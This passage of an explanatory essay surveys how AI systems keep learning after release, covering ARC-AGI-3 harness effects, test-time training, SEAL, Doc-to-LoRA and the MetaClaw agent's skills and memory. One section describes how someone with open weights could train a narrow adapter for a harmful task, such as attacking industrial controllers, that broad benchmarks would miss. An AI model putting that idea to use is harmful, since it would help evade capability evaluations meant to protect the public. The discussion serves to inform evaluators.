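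An example with one input shows how different the memoriser and ridge regression are. The only training tasks have slopes of −1 and 0.5, the new task has a slope of 1.5, and the noise level is the one Raventós and colleagues used. The memoriser settles on 0.5 after one example and stays there, because that is the closest training slope. Given noise-free examples at $x = 1$, ridge regression estimates 1.2 after one example, 1.41 after four and 1.48 after sixteen.

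With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformers behaved like the memoriser. With more, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network a better memoriser, while above it the extra training made the network better at new tasks.

The second result is surprising because memorising would still have given a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process discourages memorising. As evidence, they found that weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, though it also made the predictions worse. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is slow compared with the number of tasks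 needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially.

Raventós and colleagues call the test tasks "fundamentally new", which seems too strong. The lists were new, but every task was linear, had the same number of inputs, and came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. In Baxter's terms, the tasks came from one environment. The experiment shows that a network can learn the general method for a family of tasks from a limited sample of that family, but it didn't test whether the network could handle a different family.

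### Practice and novelty in language models

Language models plausibly learn to learn in a similar way. Text contains many short stretches with their own pattern, such as a list of translations or a table of results, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better. Pretraining would then be the outer loop, and reading the prompt the inner loop. But Raventós and colleagues point out that the tasks in a text corpus are hard to count, so their threshold has no obvious equivalent for language models. They suggest that a moderate variety of tasks may be enough for a model to learn many tasks that look quite unlike its training text.

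More recent evidence from reasoning tests suggests that it is hard to know whether a task is new to a model. Each puzzle in the ARC Prize Foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The foundation kept its test puzzles private to prevent memorisation. However, in *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation (2026) argues that developers can get round this by having a model generate similar puzzles, checking its solutions and training on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this covers the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test.

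The foundation cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that models had trained on ARC material. The prompt contained only grids of integers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles or discussions of them, but not how much of its score came from practice.

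### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning during play

The foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to make practice less useful by making the solver learn through action. It consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The first level is easy and lets the player discover the basic controls. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

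The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the baseline $h$ is the number of actions taken by roughly the median person among those who completed it. If a model completes the level in $a$ actions, it scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

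If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. The foundation says the maximum for a level is 115%, but its printed formula applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.

Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first three levels gets at most 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

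A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, since many people don't finish every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

At the launch in March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50% in the foundation's revised April figures. A model would get that score by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one of every thirteen five-level games. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's results page for the model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

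This is very fast progress, but the scores come from three different models, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 itself improved between March and September.

Systems in the foundation's public competition face much tighter limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes a 2026 entry that had one graphics processor, nine hours and no network access. The entry scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, which isn't comparable with the large commercial models' scores.

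### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize also tested Astra with different software around it, and its best score there was 99.9%. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

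OpenAI had tried these two features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that these features help.

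Those tests covered six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, compares scores from two different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none, possibly because without private reasoning the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference.

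TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison, which TNW had also made, used different harnesses for Astra (99.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%). But the headline overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, it reached 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's score on the harder ones. Astra's score depended on both a better model and a harness that let it remember.

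A harness can also contain human solutions, which would make its score much less interesting. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for particular games, and it raised Astra's average across games that its developers couldn't see. A model could still have trained on many synthetic games of the same type. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and no harness comparison can detect it.

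Both scores came from the same model, and a change in what the software retains was enough to move the result by at least 36 points. An evaluator who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would badly underestimate a product that retains the model's reasoning. Developers who build on OpenAI's interface can switch these features on themselves, without access to the weights.

But the two scores don't show that Astra improved after release. ARC Prize measured both for the same announcement, and neither followed a period of use. OpenAI says it already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, when it ran its July experiment. People using products with those features saw no improvement when the higher score appeared. The difference is best described as one of elicitation, because the Standard harness prevented the model from showing how well it could learn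 within a game. The same difference would be a change after release if a company sold the model without these features and added them later.

### Learning that starts again each time

AdA loses everything it has learned when an episode ends. In ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness carries notes through one game, and the benchmark scores a model's first encounter with each game. The benchmark would also be a poor test of longer-lasting learning, because its designers chose games that have little in common. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need.

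As with MAML's inner loop, this kind of learning can be large and fast without accumulating from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant from the earlier toy calculation, with a starting score of 30%, a ceiling of 60% and $k$ = 1%, completes an adaptation cycle on every turn. Its score rises to about 42% over a 50-turn session, but the next session starts at 30% again, even after thousands of cycles across earlier sessions. A tester who ran a full session in January would already have seen the rise to 42%.

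Operators also have a good financial reason to keep what a model has learned. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. If Astra played one of those games again with an empty memory, its operator would have to pay for much of the same exploration again.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. These programs are ordinary files, so an operator could save them for the next session and give the model a head start without changing its weights.

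## Test-time training and SEAL, which change weights for the task at hand

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights using data from the task at hand before the model answers. Like MAML's inner loop, it takes gradient steps on a few examples, but it can start from an ordinary language model.

### Training on a single puzzle

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has two to seven demonstrations of a hidden rule. If there are four, hiding the answer to one turns it into a practice question, with the other three as its demonstrations. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gives four practice puzzles with known answers. The researchers then rotated and flipped the grids, swapped colours and shuffled the demonstrations to make up to 250 practice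 puzzles from each real one.

They trained an adapter on these, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They used the standard kind, which comes from *LoRA* (2021). It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ = 128, the value used here, the adapter contains a sixteenth as many numbers as $W$. Each puzzle got at most about 250 gradient steps.

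The adapted model then solved several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle. Software turned the answers back to the original orientation and selected the two most common, since ARC allows two attempts. The model started each puzzle from its original weights with a new adapter, so changes did not accumulate across puzzles.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that gain may come from the voting, because the higher score includes it. The whole process took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

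Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the whole model on synthetic puzzles before measuring the 18.3% baseline. Some of these puzzles came from programs that produce new examples of ARC's 400 training puzzles, and others from 6,426 programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote to produce new kinds of puzzle. Surprisingly, leaving out the second group gave better results after test-time training. Preparation also affected the final score. The researchers' procedure reached 53.0% when they applied it to a model that another team had prepared for ARC.

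They tested the parts of the method on 80 puzzles with a smaller model of 1 billion parameters. (The paper labels some of these results as percentages and others as puzzles, but its arithmetic only works for puzzles.)

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No rotations, flips or other transformations | 13 |
| Each demonstration as a separate question and answer | 18 |
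| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| No training on the demonstrations' own answers | 26 |

The transformations made the biggest difference. They rely on a person knowing that a rotated ARC puzzle is still a valid puzzle with the same kind of rule, and few workplace tasks have a similar property. The researchers also tuned settings such as the learning rate on these 80 puzzles, which may have slightly inflated the results.

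The method also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, even without transformations. With ten examples per task and no special preparation, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% when it only read the examples and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Scores rose by at least two points on twelve tasks and fell by at least that much on two. A single shared adapter did better here than separate ones, probably because practice on one task helped with similar ones and the written instructions made the tasks easy to tell apart.

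Later models have surpassed these ARC scores. The paper's own comparison lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%, and by July 2026 ARC Prize's results page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Researchers still use the puzzles to study test-time training, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). The 2024 comparison of one model with and without a few minutes of training remains useful, and a tester could have made it on the model's release day.

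### SEAL: training a model to write its own training material

People designed the practice puzzles in Akyürek's method. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to make such design choices themselves. Their method, SEAL, repeats four steps.

1. The model reads some material, such as an encyclopedia passage, and writes a "self-edit". This can be new training text, settings for the training run, or both.
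2. The inner loop fine-tunes an adapter on the self-edit.
3. The adapted model takes a test, for example on questions about the passage without the passage in front of it.
4. The outer loop keeps the self-edits that led to better results and trains the model to write more like them.

In symbols, if $C$ is the material, $\tau$ the test and $SE$ the self-edit, the outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

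$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{SE \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[r(SE, \tau, \theta)\big]$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 if training on the self-edit improved the test result and 0 otherwise. MAML's outer loop searches for good starting weights, whereas SEAL's teaches the model to produce better study material. The reward depends on the model's current weights, because the same notes may help one version and not the next, so the researchers had to generate and test new self-edits in each round.

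In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply data and settings to a training procedure that people fixed in advance, so the method is less open-ended than "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model.

### What SEAL learned from encyclopedia passages

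For the knowledge experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They prompted the model to list implications of each passage. From a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932, for instance, it might infer that the bridge was in use before the Second World War. They ran two rounds of outer-loop training with 50 passages each, then tested the model with 974 questions about 200 other passages. In one version of the test, the model trained on one passage at a time, and in the other it trained on all 200 together.

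| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage produced almost no gain, so the form of the training text matters. The outer loop contributed less than the headline figure suggests. It accounts for about half of the gain over the untrained model with single passages, and for 2.8 of 11.1 points with 200 passages together, which is closer to how a deployed system would learn from documents.

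Without the outer loop, prompting the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4% accuracy, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Adding the outer loop to this prompt raised accuracy to 55.6%. The paper reports that the outer loop adds roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but it added only 2.5 points after two rounds for the prompt that asked for a long list of implications. A good part of what looks like learning to learn is therefore the elicitation of abilities the model already had.

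Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training a model and then evaluating it. A round needed 750 such tests (50 passages, five self-edits each, three repeats) and took about six hours on two H100 processors. Only training the outer loop requires these rounds. After that, updating the model on a new passage takes just one self-edit and one short training run.

The outer loop also needs a way to score each attempt. SQuAD supplies questions and correct answers with every passage, but a company's internal documents usually don't include them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, though they didn't test this.

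### The puzzle experiment

SEAL's most striking result comes from the puzzle experiment, where its evidence is weakest. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with no special training on ARC. In each self-edit, the model chose which of four kinds of practice puzzle to include, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which text to train on. The outer loop trained on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each.

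The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, for a total of 40 attempts. SEAL's settings led to a correct answer in 29 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 (20%) for the model's settings before outer-loop training. With the demonstrations in the prompt and no weight changes, the model solved none of the puzzles.

However, the researchers had chosen all 19 puzzles because this model could solve them with the best test-time training settings. One fixed configuration, designed by people, solved all eight test puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to choose reasonable settings from a short list, but it shows very little about how many ARC puzzles the model can solve. If these eight were the only solvable puzzles in the 400-puzzle evaluation set, SEAL would score about 1.5% on the full set.

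### Forgetting over successive updates

Most of these experiments started each update from the same weights. To test cumulative updates, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in sequence, updated its weights after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL's outer loop had never rewarded the model for remembering earlier passages. MIT EECS's article on the work, *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, describes fully deployed self-adapting models as "still far off".

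Eight updates are too few to show what forgetting would do over six months. Suppose each update teaches the model one passage, and each later update erases 5% of what remains of every earlier one. After $n$ updates, with a forgetting rate $f$, the model retains

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^n}{f}$$

passages' worth of knowledge. After eight updates that is 6.7 passages, and if $f$ is 1% it is 7.7. After 200 updates, the figures are 20 and 87. At 5% the model can never retain more than 20 passages' worth however often it updates, so forgetting by itself sets an adaptation ceiling. These rates are invented, but the standard errors in SEAL's test were mostly two to four points, which makes it hard to estimate a small rate from only eight updates.

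How much a model forgets also depends on how much successive tasks differ. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, analyse a linear model that learns two tasks in a row. In one method, most weights stay frozen and only $p$ task-specific weights learn from the $n$ examples of the second task. The expected forgetting then includes the term

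$$\frac{n}{p}\,\lVert q_2 - q_1 \rVert^2$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the ideal task-specific weights for the two tasks. Doubling the distance between the tasks quadruples this term. He and colleagues also prove that freezing most weights causes less forgetting than retraining everything when the two tasks are close enough. This fits the general use of adapters, although a linear model is a long way from a language model.

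Forgetting may be less of a problem for large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on an AI research blog, argues that the field long overestimated forgetting because it studied small networks. According to the essay, new learning interferes less with old learning in larger, pretrained models, and retraining the last layers can often recover what looks lost. The essay argues that it is harder to get old learning to speed up new learning, and that there is still no general method for doing so. SEAL's experiment doesn't settle either point, since it used a 7-billion-parameter model and measured only whether the model retained facts from earlier passages.

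### Networks that generate adapters

SEAL needs a training run for every new document. Several groups have since replaced that run with a hypernetwork, a second network that reads the document and outputs a finished adapter. An early version for language models, Text-to-LoRA, generated the adapter from a description of a task. *PRISP* (2026) describes Text-to-LoRA as adapting a model without gradient-based fine-tuning.

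Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, start from a slower method called context distillation. A model answers questions with a document in its prompt, and a copy without the document trains until it gives the same answers. Normally this has to be repeated for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained one hypernetwork $H_\phi$ across a very large number of documents $c$ and questions $x$ to minimise

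$$\mathbb{E}_{c,x}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\;\Big\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(\cdot \mid x)\Big)$$

The KL term measures how much the adapted model's answers without the document differ from the original model's answers with it. After this training, a network with 309 million parameters produces the adapter for a new document in one pass, with no further gradient steps.

The table shows results for questions that require combining facts from long documents. The base model has 2 billion parameters, and scores are relative to its score with the document in the prompt.

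| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |

The first method is an upper bound, because in practice nobody knows the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA was about 2,000 times faster than distillation on 25 generated questions, and more accurate. The accuracy advantage depends on how long distillation is allowed to run. On a sample of 100 SQuAD passages, distillation improved from 50.6% with 20 questions to 65.0% with 100, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to overtake Doc-to-LoRA's 86.6% with hundreds or thousands of questions. With that many questions, each update would take far longer than ten minutes.

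Because the hypernetwork is trained to reproduce what the model can already do with the document in its prompt, a January test with the same documents in the prompt gives a rough upper limit on what these adapters could add. The limit fails for documents that don't fit in the prompt. In a test that hid a four-digit number in filler text, the base model's accuracy dropped sharply beyond its context window of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), while Doc-to-LoRA remained almost perfect up to 40,000. A prompt test also gives no such limit for test-time training on ARC, which took models well past what they could do by reading the demonstrations.

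Later systems are designed to store more information in the adapter. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's weights from information in the layers below it, whereas in ordinary training the changes to early layers also depend on later ones. Their hypernetwork passes information in both directions. They trained it on 6 billion tokens of text before training it to answer questions, and report no sign of a capacity limit as they scaled it up. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) also generates all the adapter's weights jointly in one pass.

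These systems are much faster than SEAL, but there is less evidence that they work broadly. Their main tests consist of questions about a document, which measure knowledge more than skill. Some results suggest wider uses. Charakorn and colleagues fed their hypernetwork the activations of a model that can process images. This let a text-only model classify pictures into ten categories with 75% accuracy, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had trained on images. *vSFT* (2026) uses an adapter generator to update an agent repeatedly from a supervisor's written feedback, and cites other projects that turn code repositories and agents' skills into adapters.

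A system can store a separate adapter for each document and lose nothing, because a new adapter doesn't overwrite an old one, but it then has to pick the right adapter for each question. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that Doc-to-LoRA may assume every later question is about the stored document, so loading the wrong adapter could do harm. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters also grow by a fixed amount for every 8,000 tokens of text. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider separate adapters unsustainable for a continuous stream of documents. They combine the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents and generate one adapter of fixed size from them. This worked better than merging finished adapters, but because the size is fixed, adding documents must eventually leave less room for each.

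### Who can change the weights

These methods change a deployed system only if someone is allowed to run them on it. The main experiments by Akyürek, Zweiger and Charakorn all used models with downloadable weights. Companies with commercial models often give users less access. Some offer a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the company trains and hosts a customised version, while others don't let customers change the weights at all.

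| | Open weights | Fine-tuning service | Developer-only weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update | Anyone with the files and enough hardware | Customers, using methods the company permits | The developer |
| Data and feedback | Whatever they have, including automatic tests | Examples or graded answers that the customer supplies | The developer's own data, often including user feedback |
| Who sees the result | Only the person who made it, unless they share it | The customer, and the company if it checks | The developer first, then users |
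| Reach | People who obtain the changed weights or adapter | Usually the customer's own users | Everyone who uses the updated version |

Adapting a model with open weights takes modest hardware. Akyürek's procedure needed only one processor, and SEAL's knowledge experiments used two. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a more everyday use, a personal adapter that rewrites machine-edited text in its owner's style. The system trains and stores only that user's adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model's developer may never learn that the adapted version exists, and the release-day evaluation covers only the original model.

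A fine-tuning service allows much less experimentation than open weights do. Customers could upload practice examples built from a task's demonstrations, but they might not control the training objective or get a result within minutes. SEAL's outer loop would need hundreds of separate training runs. Doc-to-LoRA wouldn't work through a service that only accepts examples, because it reads the model's internal activations at every layer and inserts weights directly. The company running the service could offer any of these methods itself. It can also screen the training data and test the customised model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do after release.

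When only the developer can change a model's weights, users influence them through the feedback the developer chooses to collect, as with Cursor's coding models.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how models could learn by updating their weights, points out that providers save money by processing many users' requests together through the same weights. Separate weights for each user would disrupt this, so the essay predicts that the first large applications will compute updates offline and share them among many users, or maintain custom versions for companies that pay enough. Small adapters weaken this argument somewhat because they let users share nearly all of the weights, and *LoRA* already presented quick switching between tasks as an advantage for hosted services.

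### When a narrow gain is enough

None of this work shows that a model that trains itself after release gets better in general. SEAL's eight puzzles were preselected, and its passages came from one dataset. Even on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers the widest range of tasks here, each adapter in the main experiment trained on ten examples of the task it was then tested on. An evaluator can learn little from these results about whether a model has become a better scientist or programmer.

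A broad average is the wrong measure for some risks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an update raises the score on one from 10% to 60% without affecting the others. The average rises by half a point, which most testers would dismiss as noise. But if that task is breaking into a common type of industrial controller, the update matters a great deal. Test-time training has produced uneven gains on BIG-Bench Hard, where the average rose by 7.3 points but a few tasks with clear structural rules, such as matching brackets, rose by 20 to 50 points.

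Someone with a harmful purpose would also look for tasks where a little training works, much as Zweiger and colleagues did when they selected puzzles. Preselection is therefore less of a defect when the concern is misuse, although the SEAL result is not evidence about any particular dangerous task. The person would need suitable examples, a model that already has most of the underlying abilities and, for a method like SEAL, a quick way to score attempts. Software is probably easier than laboratory work in this respect, because an attack on a test computer works or fails within minutes, whereas a laboratory procedure may take weeks to produce a result.

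Forgetting does little to stop an attacker who has access to a model's open weights. The attacker can train a separate adapter for one job, ignore any damage it does to the model's other abilities, and remove it afterwards. Forgetting is a bigger problem for a company that wants its assistant to improve across all its work, because the company has to worry about every ability an update might damage.

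## MetaClaw and agents that keep notes and skills

An agent can also keep what it learns between sessions by saving text, as GitHub's Copilot does. MetaClaw, an experimental agent from March 2026, both saves text and updates its weights. When it fails at tasks, a language model writes short instructions, called skills, that go into MetaClaw's prompt immediately. Its weights change more slowly, through reinforcement learning while the user is asleep or away.

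### Two speeds of learning

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, describe the agent as a pair $(\theta, S)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $S$ is its library of skills. For each task $\tau$, software finds the skills closest in meaning to the task and adds them to the prompt. The agent then chooses its actions $a$ by

$$a \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \tau, \mathrm{Retrieve}(S, \tau)\big)$$

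The fast loop changes only $S$.

1. The agent attempts tasks with its current library, and a reward model scores each attempt.
2. Software sets the failed attempts aside.
3. Once enough failures have accumulated, a language model reads up to six of them, along with the names of the existing skills, and writes one or more new skills.
4. The new skills join the library and are available for the next task.

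A skill has 6 to 15 lines, with steps to follow, an example and a mistake to avoid. One skill tells the agent to copy a file before changing it. The system wrote it after a failure on day 2 of a simulated month. On day 19, the agent followed this skill and backed up a project file before editing it. Without the skill, the same model overwrote the file and scored zero.

The slow loop changes $\theta$. Attempts that didn't fail go into a training buffer, and when the buffer is large enough and the user is away, a cloud service trains an adapter on them. MetaClaw counts the user as away during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. It waits because loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so the weights lag behind the skills by days or longer.

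### Keeping old attempts out of training

Suppose the agent edits ten files without making backups, fails each time, and then gets the backup skill. The ten low rewards came from the agent without the skill, so training on them would adjust the weights to correct a mistake that the prompt already prevents.

MetaClaw therefore labels every attempt with the version of the skill library in use. The failures that lead to a new version go only to the skill writer. When the version changes, MetaClaw deletes all earlier attempts from the training buffer. MAML similarly uses separate examples for its inner and outer loops.

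This rule can waste a lot of data. If the library changed every day and training needed three days of attempts, training would never start. Xia and colleagues are inconsistent about how strictly they apply it. Their algorithm empties the buffer at every change, but elsewhere they describe a buffer that combines attempts from several versions.

### Gains over 44 simulated workdays

Xia and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 934 questions, with 346 in a 30-day part and 588 in a 14-day part. Some are multiple choice. Others require the agent to create or edit a file that must pass every automated check. The agent gets feedback on its previous answer as it works through the questions. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 with and without skills, using the same prompts and tools, and ran the weight updates only on Kimi.

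| Model and version | Part I accuracy | Part I files passed | Part II accuracy | Part II files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no adaptation | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, no adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

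Skills raised Kimi's accuracy by six or seven points, and weight updates added another twelve or thirteen. In Part I, skills alone didn't help Kimi pass more file checks. In one task, a skill gave Kimi the right date format for a deployment record, but Kimi left out a required field. After the weight updates, it included all four fields. Xia and colleagues say that skills left Part I file results unchanged for both models, although their figures for GPT-5.2 show a small rise.

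Xia and colleagues didn't test weight updates without skills, so their experiment can't show whether the extra twelve points depended on the skills or whether, as they claim, the two loops strengthen each other. Weight updates also slightly lowered Kimi's multiple-choice results, and all versions did about equally badly in the last and hardest week of Part I.

The later tasks closely resembled those that had produced the skills. Part II has five unstated house rules, which take effect between day 1 and day 10. For example, all times in a file must use the +08:00 time zone, and every finished task needs a line in a log. Once the agent has a skill for the time zone, it can apply that skill to any later file that contains a time. The full version's pass rate on files rose from about 9% in the first four days to 100% on days 12 and 14, so a score from the first day was soon badly out of date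 for this kind of work.

Much of the gain from skills may come from knowledge of one imaginary workplace. No model, however capable, could have guessed the +08:00 rule, for example. A baseline given all five rules in its prompt on day 1 would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

Xia and colleagues also added skills to AutoResearchClaw, a program that turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages. The retry rate for stages fell from 10.5% to 7.9%, though fewer retries don't necessarily mean better papers. The system wrote these skills from failures in AutoResearchClaw itself, and the runs with and without skills used the same research topic. The method of writing skills worked in a second setting, which Xia and colleagues call cross-domain transfer, but they didn't show that skills from office files help with research.

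### When notes help and when they harm

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model keeps revising its notes. They started with 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it updated its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the results show that this is roughly the share it still solved.)

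Stronger models also improved at first and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own notes in a coding agent for 400 steps.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so some decline from it was likely, but the 22-point decline for two of the models seems too large to explain that way. Zhang and colleagues also say that all four models ended at or below their scores without notes, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without notes.

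Rewriting old notes did more damage than any other step. In another test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with the usual procedure, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not rewrite them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of solved puzzles. MetaClaw only adds skills, so it avoids the rewriting step, but it also cannot remove a bad skill.

The survey *Always-On Agents* attributes this kind of decline to the amount of text written, not to any single bad note. Zhang and colleagues' results don't fully support that. Deleting one set of instructions from a shopping agent's memory raised its pass rate, because those instructions had made it keep clicking "next" instead of buying anything.

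Memory can still help with new tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They froze each memory before testing it on tasks not used to build it, and repeated everything three times. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, average success was 40.6% without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons and 53.5% with stored records of past attempts. Their own design, which keeps the records but writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards that guidance, reached 59.9%.

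The title fits Llama-4-Scout better than the other models. Storing both lessons and records gave worse results with this model than storing either one alone. ExpeL, an older method that stores lessons, cut its success on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

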